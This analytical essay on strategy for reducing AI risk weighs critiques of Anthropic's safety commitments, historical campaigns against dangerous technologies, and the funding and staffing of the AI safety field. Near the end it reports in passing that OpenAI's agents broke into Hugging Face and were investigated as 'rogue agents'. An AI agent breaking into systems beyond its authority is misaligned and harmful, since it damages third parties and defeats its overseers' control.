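Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, made that comparison in late 2025 and concluded that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He argues that its leaders have repeatedly dropped or weakened promises that became inconvenient. Readers can compare his main charges with public documents.

| Samin's charge | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Anthropic promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, then pushed it | *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) promises only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. In March 2024 the company presented Claude 3 Opus as leading the frontier. |
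| It stopped acting as if alignment might be extremely hard | *Core Views* says to assume this might be so until there is sufficient evidence against it. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. |
| It dropped safety commitments without saying so | The 2023 scaling policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Later versions omit both promises. |
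| It fought the kind of regulation it had called for | In July 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory tests and audits during training. In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to penalise companies for poor precautions until a catastrophe was imminent or had happened. |
| Its co-founder Jack Clark misled people about New York's RAISE Act | Clark wrote that the fines were a risk to smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. |

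The charge about the frontier rests mostly on private conversations. Samin reports that Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that also invested early, both believed Amodei had made a commitment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, came away thinking that Anthropic would release only second-best models. Some employees replied that this had been the company's strategy at the time but never a promise. We can't tell from the documents what Amodei said. But if several people with money or influence independently formed the same false impression, he was at least careless about something very important.

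The charges about the scaling policy and the lobbying are the strongest, because anyone can read the texts. When Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests in advance, in October 2024, it left this out of its list of changes. The next version's list included the change but attributed it to the wrong revision. Hiding a revision makes a policy much less useful to employees who rely on it, even though the company may have good reasons for the revision itself. Samin also counts nine changes that Anthropic requested to SB 1047 and finds that it got five in full and three in part. Anthropic still never formally supported the bill.

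Anthropic argued in its defence that nobody yet knew what good safety practice looked like, so a law that dictated it in detail could do harm. That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules, but a weak one against checking whether a company follows its own policy. Clark's statement is harder to defend, because a company that spends $100 million on computing power is small only compared with Anthropic.

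Some of Samin's other charges can't be checked because he doesn't name his sources. He claims that Anthropic privately tried to weaken European rules, and that Clark pressed a congressman in December 2024 for federal pre-emption of state laws. One allegation has a named witness, the former employee Neel Nanda. A co-founder said that some of the company's old non-disparagement agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but Nanda says his explicitly forbade it.

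Samin argues more broadly that leaders who were honestly learning would sometimes change their minds toward more caution, whereas Anthropic's leaders kept moving toward less. But the six decisions weren't independent. A single discovery, for example that rivals would race whatever Anthropic did, could honestly have weakened several commitments at once. The chance that all six would favour less caution was therefore higher than the one in 64 it would be if they were independent and equally likely to go either way. A critic looking for broken promises will also tend to find the changes that fit.

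Events since Samin wrote support both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause, as he might have predicted. Later that year it delayed a training run, though no accident had forced it to, and Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, which goes well beyond what the company had accepted in 2024. Anthropic's leaders can evidently move towards caution, but the record still gives employees good reason to give more weight to what the company is obliged to do than to what its leaders say they intend.

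### Is the fear a business strategy?

Other critics make nearly the opposite accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Sacks claims that Anthropic frightens governments into passing laws that small rivals can't afford to follow. Ted Cruz, JD Vance and some critics on the left have made similar arguments.

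For years, most leaders of large companies played down the risk of extinction from AI. If talk of extinction were mainly a way for these companies to protect themselves, most of their leaders should have joined in. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI as capable as people arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought it overhyped. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047.

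The timing doesn't fit well either. In February 2015, ten months before he and his partners announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He talked about extinction less as the company approached profitability. He may have used fear to raise money and recruit researchers at first, then dropped it once profit required optimism. But that would be a way to attract support for a new company, which is different from using regulation to protect an established one.

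Sacks says that Anthropic drives regulation and Samin says that it obstructs regulation, so they can't both be entirely right. Each could be partly right if Anthropic wants laws that require roughly what it already does. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is close to that, but it does little to hinder start-ups because its main duties fall only on large companies.

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, with sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists. The analogy is a good description of how a coalition can form, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. Supporters' motives also don't show whether a law is good, so it is more useful to ask whom the law covers, what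 it costs them and whether the companies choose their own inspectors.

Campaigners can have commercial interests too. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Opponents said he stood to profit from the bill. He gave up his stake in July 2024 and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

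### Advocates can be captured too

Campaign groups also need money, allies and a reason to exist. *Ambivalent Agents*, a study of English organisations that promote social mobility, describes how such groups can end up stabilising the system they set out to reform. They depend on funders, deliver whatever the funders' targets measure, and adopt a professional style of governance.

AI advocacy groups also depend on funders, who like results they can count, such as signatures, meetings and views. A group that needs to report more supporters every year has a reason to weaken its statement until nearly anyone will sign. It also has a reason to overstate the danger, because donors may lose interest if the news is good. Anyone who worries about the incentives of AI company employees should worry about these too.

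Samin describes one way a company might influence advocates without paying them. He says that Anthropic's strong opposition to SB 1047 made some groups linked to effective altruism less willing to spend money supporting the bill. He doesn't name the groups, so this is hard to check. If he is right, their respect for Anthropic's judgement, which may have been sincere, had much the same effect as a bribe.

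A political party can capture a group by giving it access. If one party introduces the group's bills and invites it to hearings, the group may stop criticising that party and lose the ability to work with the other. The Alliance for Secure AI showed some independence when it declined to endorse the Sanders bill, although a group that wanted to keep Republican allies would also have had reason to decline.

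The authorities can also absorb a protest by accommodating it. Fuller notes that after the protests of the 1960s, American towns introduced permits for marches, which gave protesters a legal way to march and took away much of their power to disrupt. By her account, organisers of mass civil disobedience now often tell the police in advance which law they will break and when. Everyone behaves politely, and she asks whether such protests have any effect on the people in power.

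### What people can do about it

Refusing equity removes one conflict of interest, but it is expensive. Hendrycks advises Elon Musk's xAI for a token salary of one dollar and holds no shares in the company. Few people can afford that, and Carlsmith points out that if safety staff alone took a large pay cut, good researchers would have a reason to choose capabilities work instead. He also discusses paying safety staff as much as everyone else, but entirely in cash. This would remove their stake in the share price but not their fear of losing a large salary.

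Samin asks Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. It's a good idea, but the most important conditions are hard to specify. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has said he would want no part of building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh. Nobody could easily tell whether a condition like that had been met.

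Narrower conditions, such as Carlsmith's insistence on being free to write publicly or Nicholas Carlini's one-year limit, are easier to keep. A friend outside the company can ask about them on a particular date. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement shows that some people act on such principles, but we can't infer from one case how many others gave in.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier, but it can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different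 from evaluating safety, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a bias corrects for it.

Companies' public commitments have a mixed record. Anthropic published its scaling policy but was still able to rewrite it. Samin could document the changes only because the earlier text was public. A promise is more useful if an outsider keeps a copy and the company must explain every change, as SB 53 now requires for published frameworks.

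Evaluators can protect themselves by refusing payment from the companies they evaluate, as METR does, though they still need those companies' permission to see the models. Nonprofits can spread their funding across enough donors that losing any one of them wouldn't force them to close. A group that loses 20% of its budget could cut spending and carry on, but one that loses 80% would probably not survive. The donors also have to be independent of one another, because five donors whose fortunes all consist of Anthropic shares may give a group little more freedom than one would.

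## What earlier movements achieved

People who feared earlier technologies also had to choose between working on them, leaving and applying pressure from outside. Enough time has passed to see what most of these people achieved, although historians often disagree about how they did it.

### The scientists who built the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. After chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. He drafted a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The founders of AI companies have reasoned similarly.

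It's hard to tell how much the letter changed. Roosevelt set up a committee, which authorised only $6,000 for research, according to Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that the US spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the first three. He gives much of the credit for the increase to Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, who flew to the US to find out why nobody had responded to a British report on the bomb. The committee's chairman had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists.

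Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the US might well have built the bomb at about the same time without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the letter "vital".

Germany never came close to an atomic bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known this. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the race rested on a mistake. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew, but he notes that signs of American work led the Germans to speed up slightly, and that Soviet spies used American results to speed up their own country's bomb. Anyone who joins an AI company because they fear a rival runs similar risks.

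Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project for the same reason as Szilard. By late 1944 he knew that Germany had abandoned its bomb, so he asked to leave Los Alamos. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief there had a thick file accusing him of planning to give secrets to the Soviets. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Rotblat told people he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

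According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. Colleagues most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. They planned to join the debate about its use after the first test, which came only three weeks before Hiroshima. Others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, and nobody could follow his example without knowing why he had left.

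Those who stayed and objected did no better. On 11 June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would make an arms race harder to prevent, and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The government's advisory committee had already recommended use without warning ten days before the report was finished (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then advised against a demonstration.

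Szilard tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 colleagues signed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August. An assistant at the War Department then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Few of the signers could keep working in the weapons industry.

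By then the scientists had little leverage. The bombs were nearly ready, so even a mass resignation would have come too late, and secrecy kept the scientists from appealing to the public. In a report that *Linkpost* reviews, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis go further and argue that only the decision-maker can reliably affect such decisions. That seems too strong, since Oliphant changed American policy without being a decision-maker. But he was urging a government to acquire a powerful weapon. Szilard also got a hearing when he did that, and failed when he asked for restraint.

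Like the atomic bomb project, AI development involves fear of a rival and a danger that lies mostly in the future. AI developers are much freer than the atomic scientists were, since they can resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did, and no general can suppress their letters. But while Truman could have ruled out the bomb's use with a single order, nobody can halt several competing companies in more than one country. Timing matters for AI too, so staff who want conditions on how a company uses a model should ask for them while the company still needs their work to build it.

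### Pugwash and the test ban

Rotblat had more influence after he left the Manhattan Project. With the philosopher Bertrand Russell, he helped start the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They met in private, discussed arms control and took what they learned back to their governments. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, finds that the conferences ran on very little money. The American branch wanted a budget of $50,000 in 1963, and in most years it had about half that.

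A public campaign against nuclear tests in the atmosphere grew at the same time. Radioactive fallout from the tests ended up in milk, and some parents sent their children's baby teeth to laboratories to be tested for radioactive strontium. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned the president that the political losses from testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". The US, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests in 1958 but resumed them in 1961. That November, women in 60 American cities held a one-day strike. Organisers put the number at 50,000, according to Robinson (2021) in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*.

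In *Looking Back*, Wittner gives Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-chaired the campaign group SANE, a large role in bringing about the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In April 1963 he spent six hours persuading an angry Khrushchev that a dispute over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering a new approach to the Soviet Union, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech in June, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August.

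People close to these events credit different groups. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited SANE, the women's movement and the chemist Linus Pauling with persuading Kennedy, rather than arms controllers inside the government. British Pugwash (2025) writes that the Pugwash conferences are widely credited with laying the foundations for the treaty. Karnofsky finds that historians associate Pugwash with the treaty, and that some people involved in the negotiations credited the conferences directly. But Christiansen and Simonen (2025), who wrote a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest".

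The evidence may never settle this. Pugwash's meetings were private, and it has no central archive (Rubinson, *Pugwash literature review*, 2019). One reviewer in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) also notes that Rotblat himself wrote much of the early history.

The best-studied case is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. At the Pugwash conferences, American scientists argued that such defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get past them. Some of their Soviet colleagues came to agree and took the argument to Moscow. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* concludes that this probably helped bring about the treaty, though Soviet leaders already had other reasons to want limits. It also suggests that missile defence turned out to be something of a side issue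 in slowing the arms race.

The test ban ended most fallout, but testing continued underground, and well over half of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The ban also removed the harm that had made people protest. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* describes how the movement shrank from the mid-1960s, partly because many people thought the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the danger. The Vietnam War also drew activists away. AI campaigners could face the same problem if a law stops break-ins by rogue agents, which people notice, but leaves companies free to build a superintelligence.

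Like nuclear testing, AI involves rival states and a small number of developers. But it hasn't yet caused a harm like fallout, which reached families through their milk and clearly came from the tests campaigners wanted to stop. The test ban was also easy to verify, because countries can detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. Negotiators got past the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Nobody can detect a training run from another continent in the same way. AI companies also earn money from their models, whereas atmospheric tests weren't a commercial product.

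### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists voluntarily paused some of their own research in the 1970s. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, all researchers complied.

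In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

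This is the best precedent for what AI companies now call pacing. The researchers stopped before anyone had been hurt, used the time to agree on safeguards, and got a funding body to enforce them. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. At about that time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier. The American rules also didn't bind private companies that took no federal money. Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, started in 1976.

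The pause had several advantages that a pause on AI would lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and waiting a few months did them little harm. Hardly anyone was making money from the technology yet. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research.

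AI researchers have already tried to copy Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same site, where participants drew up 23 principles. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever both endorsed the principles. No funder or similar body required researchers to follow them, and the race to develop AI got much faster over the next few years.

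### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the US and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was easy to explain, and because it applied to both sides, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone.

The nuclear freeze campaign became one of the largest in American history, but the United States and the Soviet Union never froze their arsenals. About a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, and that year voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on a freeze approved it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour, but the Senate rejected the idea. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

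Supporters argue that the movement succeeded indirectly. Reagan began to speak more about peace, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that scrapped all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. *The Power of Protest* credits this treaty, among other measures, to the worldwide disarmament movement. Others credit Reagan's military build-up, which they think forced the Soviets to negotiate, or Gorbachev himself.

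The timing fits Gorbachev best, since he took power in 1985, after the American campaign had peaked. But the movement may still have influenced him. According to Karnofsky, Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons, and Wittner thinks the wider antinuclear movement heavily influenced Gorbachev. A campaign that fails to win over its own government can still help to change a rival government. American AI campaigners rarely count effects in China when they judge their work, and those effects could be good or bad.

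Campaigners on AI have the same trouble turning agreement into votes as the nuclear freeze campaign did. Polls usually found that more than 70% of Americans supported the freeze, but many of them must have voted for Reagan. The freeze campaign had the advantage that most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. The freeze also involved only two governments, which owned almost all the world's warheads and could count each other's missile silos by satellite. An AI treaty would need better verification, and it would have to restrain companies that expect enormous profits.

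### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have had more success with companies than most AI campaigners have. From about 2015, several American groups focused on restaurants and supermarkets instead of egg farms. They asked each company to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date. If it refused, they attacked its brand with protests, advertisements and undercover footage of caged hens. McDonald's made the promise for the US and Canada in September 2015, and within about two years more than 200 American companies had made similar promises.

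The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, reported in 2024 that companies around the world had fulfilled nearly nine in ten of the cage-free egg pledges due by then. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 12% in 2016 to about 40% in 2024, but fulfilling every American pledge would require about 70%. Counting pledges makes progress look greater than counting hens does, because a small restaurant chain's pledge counts as much as a giant supermarket's and many large companies had until the end of 2025. Some of those companies abandoned their goals early, including the supermarket chain Kroger, which replaced its goal of 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 with about 70% by 2030.

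The campaigns deserve only part of the credit for the increase, because laws also contributed. California, for example, has banned the sale of eggs from caged hens since 2022. But pledges and laws probably helped each other, because a company that has already agreed to change has less reason to oppose a law that makes its competitors do the same. Amodei hopes for something similar with AI safety.

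AI companies are also few and have valuable brands, but a frontier company that stopped training new models would give up its main business, while a restaurant can switch to cage-free eggs for a few cents per meal. A closer parallel would be to pressure the companies that buy AI. Campaigners could ask banks and hospitals to use only models that an independent auditor had examined, which would cost them little. A promise to develop AI responsibly has no deadline or measurable result, so campaigners could instead ask for commitments that outsiders can check, just as anyone can check whether a supermarket still sells eggs from caged hens after its deadline.

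### Modified crops in Europe

European campaigners almost completely stopped the use of a profitable technology, genetically modified food, in Europe. The first large shipments of modified American soya arrived in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials had spent years telling the public that beef was safe, so few people trusted them about modified food. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, newspapers joined in, and by 1999 most big British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

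Governments followed, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The US, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. European farmers still grow very few modified crops. When the EU let its members ban cultivation individually in 2015, 17 of the 28 did so throughout their territory. Only one modified crop, a type of maize, has been grown in the EU on any scale in recent years, mostly in Spain.

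So a campaign can defeat large companies and the US government even when the technology is already on sale. The campaign against modified soya was easier to win because shoppers gained nothing obvious from the crop, which mainly helped farmers control weeds, and supermarkets could easily buy something else. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and would notice if they disappeared.

The victory was also only regional. Farmers in North and South America planted modified crops on a huge scale, and Europe still imports millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed. A regional victory was enough for people who wanted to keep the crops out of European fields, but it wouldn't be enough with AI, because a superintelligence built in one country could kill people everywhere. European governments could also restrict modified crops without fearing a military disadvantage, whereas many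 American politicians think that slowing AI would let China overtake the United States.

Most scientific bodies that have reviewed the evidence think the approved genetically modified crops are as safe to eat as ordinary ones. The campaign's success therefore shows that public distrust can stop a technology whether or not it is dangerous. This may encourage people who are confident that AI is dangerous, but it also means that such movements can block useful technology.

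### How far to trust the comparisons

These cases are famous, and campaigns often become famous because of how they turned out. Suppose 200 campaigns tried to restrain a technology and 10 succeeded. If historians wrote about 8 of the successes and 12 of the failures, a reader would conclude that 40% of campaigns succeed, when the true figure is 5%. William Gamson's study of 53 protest groups is less prone to this bias because he drew a sample instead of choosing well-known examples.

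One reader of the study of Pugwash and missile defence raised this objection. The author replied that she wanted to learn how much good such meetings can do at their best, not how much they usually do. Knowing the best case is useful for a donor who can fund many projects and needs only one to succeed, but someone with a single career also needs to know how often similar work achieves nothing.

Several influences also overlapped before the test ban: private meetings of scientists, mass protests, a go-between with access to both leaders, and a crisis over Cuba that nearly caused a nuclear war. Any of these might have failed to produce a treaty without the others, so their separate contributions can't be added up. A private adviser, for example, may persuade a politician only because protesters have made that politician nervous. It is therefore risky to conclude from the treaty that work on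 AI risk needs more protests, or more quiet diplomacy.

People with a stake in how an event is remembered often shape the accounts of it. Wellerstein describes how the US government inserted Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official history of the bomb. It was harder to criticise the people who built the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary. Campaigners and donors also have reasons to exaggerate what their own side achieved, and AI companies may one day exaggerate what the pauses of 2026 achieved.

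Survivorship bias also distorts the record. If the Cold War had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study why Pugwash failed. The test ban and later treaties may have prevented such a war, or people may have been lucky, and their survival is weak evidence for either explanation.

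## Where people and money go, and where one more person helps

How much one more person would add to a path today depends partly on how many people are already on it, how much money they have and what they still lack, so it can't be judged from history alone.

### Who works on what

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. His list divides between the paths roughly like this:

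| Path | Full-time staff | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and policy work on safety inside frontier companies | 110 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Technical research, testing and training outside them | 530 | METR, Redwood Research, university groups |
| Policy and governance outside them | 390 | Centre for the Governance of AI, European AI Office |
| Advocacy | 80 | PauseAI, ControlAI, Future of Life Institute |

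McAleese's numbers are rough. He listed Apart Research twice. He credited a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but a reader from the centre thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader, who works in academic safety research, thought the total was much too low, because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to an organisation that calls itself a safety organisation. The company figure is also out of date, because it includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, which has since begun moving well over 100 people into safety and security.

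Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be smaller than the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, which had about 5,600 and 10,500 employees on LinkedIn in July 2026. The field is also much smaller than other causes. The head of CeSIA notes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that 3,907 nongovernmental organisations had observer status at the UN climate talks by 2025, while McAleese found 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety.

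### Who pays

The funding platform Manifund keeps a list of the main donors. The figures here come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
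| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

Manifund compiled these figures from public grant lists, job advertisements and private conversations. Many are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it through another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain because, by November, the foundation still hadn't published a list of its grants in this area.

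Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the 2026 total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower count that covers technical safety, security and building up the field: $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Work to get rules adopted receives much less money than work on what the rules should be. Dickens's quick estimate is that it receives less than a tenth as much as research.

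OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026), about 60 times what all the listed funders gave that year. It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Founding a careful competitor has also become extremely expensive. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power before it went public, according to Mowshowitz's calculations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Most of this money isn't for safety, and the funders' totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

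Donor funding for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of people who can use it. Expected giving more than tripled in a year, while McAleese found that the number of technical safety staff had been growing by about 21% a year. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

Organisations find it much harder to hire researchers with the experience to supervise others, and managers who can run a growing organisation and also understand its purpose, than to hire beginners. By one estimate, research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 newcomers in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field.

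Donors are short of staff too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Employers have a reason to make their jobs sound important, and some or all of that money might have been granted without the new hire. Even if the hire only gets the money to the same groups a year sooner, that may be worth a great deal.

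### Diminishing returns

The first people in a field usually take the most valuable projects, so later arrivals tend to add less. Suppose that doubling the number of people on any path would cut existential risk by one percentage point. Each of the 80 newcomers needed to double the number of advocates would then cut the risk by 0.0125 points on average. Each of the 530 needed to double the number of technical people outside the companies would cut it by about 0.0019 points, less than a sixth as much.

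But the two doublings may not be equally valuable. If governments are very unlikely to restrain AI developers, doubling the number of advocates might cut the risk by only 0.1 points. Each new advocate would then cut it by 0.00125 points, less than a new researcher would. In this example, advocacy is the better choice if doubling it does at least 15% as much good as doubling outside research.

A field can therefore be small because people have neglected it or because it is hopeless, and you can't tell which from the headcount. It helps to ask why people stay away. CeSIA's head thinks they avoid advocacy because research has higher status and is safer to fund, which would make advocacy neglected. If capable people have tried something for years and given up, it may be hopeless. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute largely gave up on alignment research because it seemed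 hopeless to them. Someone who thinks they were wrong could take their departure as a reason to work on it.

Some fields are also too small to achieve anything yet. A treaty to limit AI needs equipment that can detect cheating, inspectors who can use it and diplomats who can negotiate the terms. Any two of these might be almost useless without the third, so the person who provides the missing one can add more than anyone before them.

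### What people in the field want more of

In the February 2026 survey of leaders in the field, taken before the Summit on Existential Security, 58 people also each chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the US. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

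The question was about extra resources, and technical research already has the most staff, so the other 85% may still think such research is important.

Of the 59 attendees who responded, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over.

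Critics objected that the organisers had invited many people with similar views, and that widely read essays written for the meeting had urged more attention to human power grabs. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. One attendee thought only about half of the field's main schools of thought were decently represented.

A different group gave different answers. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts for the research nonprofit FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine a world where AI would have caused an existential catastrophe if the safety community hadn't prevented it, and to say what the community had done. They most often said that it had:

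- found technical solutions;
- spread a concern for safety among AI researchers;
- promoted sensible regulation;
- helped to build a basic science of AI.

The research they were most excited about was interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests of how models behave, and governance research.

The interviewees disagreed about the AI safety community's mistakes. Some thought it had ignored policy for too long, while others thought calls for a pause were unhelpful. Other complaints were that it relied too much on theory, kept to itself, put people off with extreme views and contributed to the AI race by supporting leading companies. Many criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody there was available to respond. A handful thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of change.

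Technical work came first in McLean's interviews but near the bottom at the summit. Opinion may have moved towards policy in the two years between them, but the questions also differed, and a person can believe that a technical solution will save the world while also thinking that the next million dollars should go to lobbyists.

People from other professions notice other problems. The 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 named regulatory capture, job disruption and the erosion of democracy among their top concerns. A recommendation deserves more weight when it goes against the respondent's own interests. The head of an advocacy group who wants more advocates may well be right, but the same recommendation from a researcher would be stronger evidence.

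### How the paths depend on each other

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Redwood depends on donations, including about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Legislators can use findings like theirs to argue for a law that covers models still in development, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. If Congress passed it, each company's staff would have to assess the risks, run the monitoring and answer government evaluators honestly. A company whose staff didn't care could satisfy many of the rules without doing this work well.

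Officials also have to enforce the law, and CeSIA's head warns that they may not, citing the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has hardly ever been strongly enforced against social media companies. Public concern gives officials a reason to act and managers a reason to comply. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but someone still has to use that support to press particular officials.

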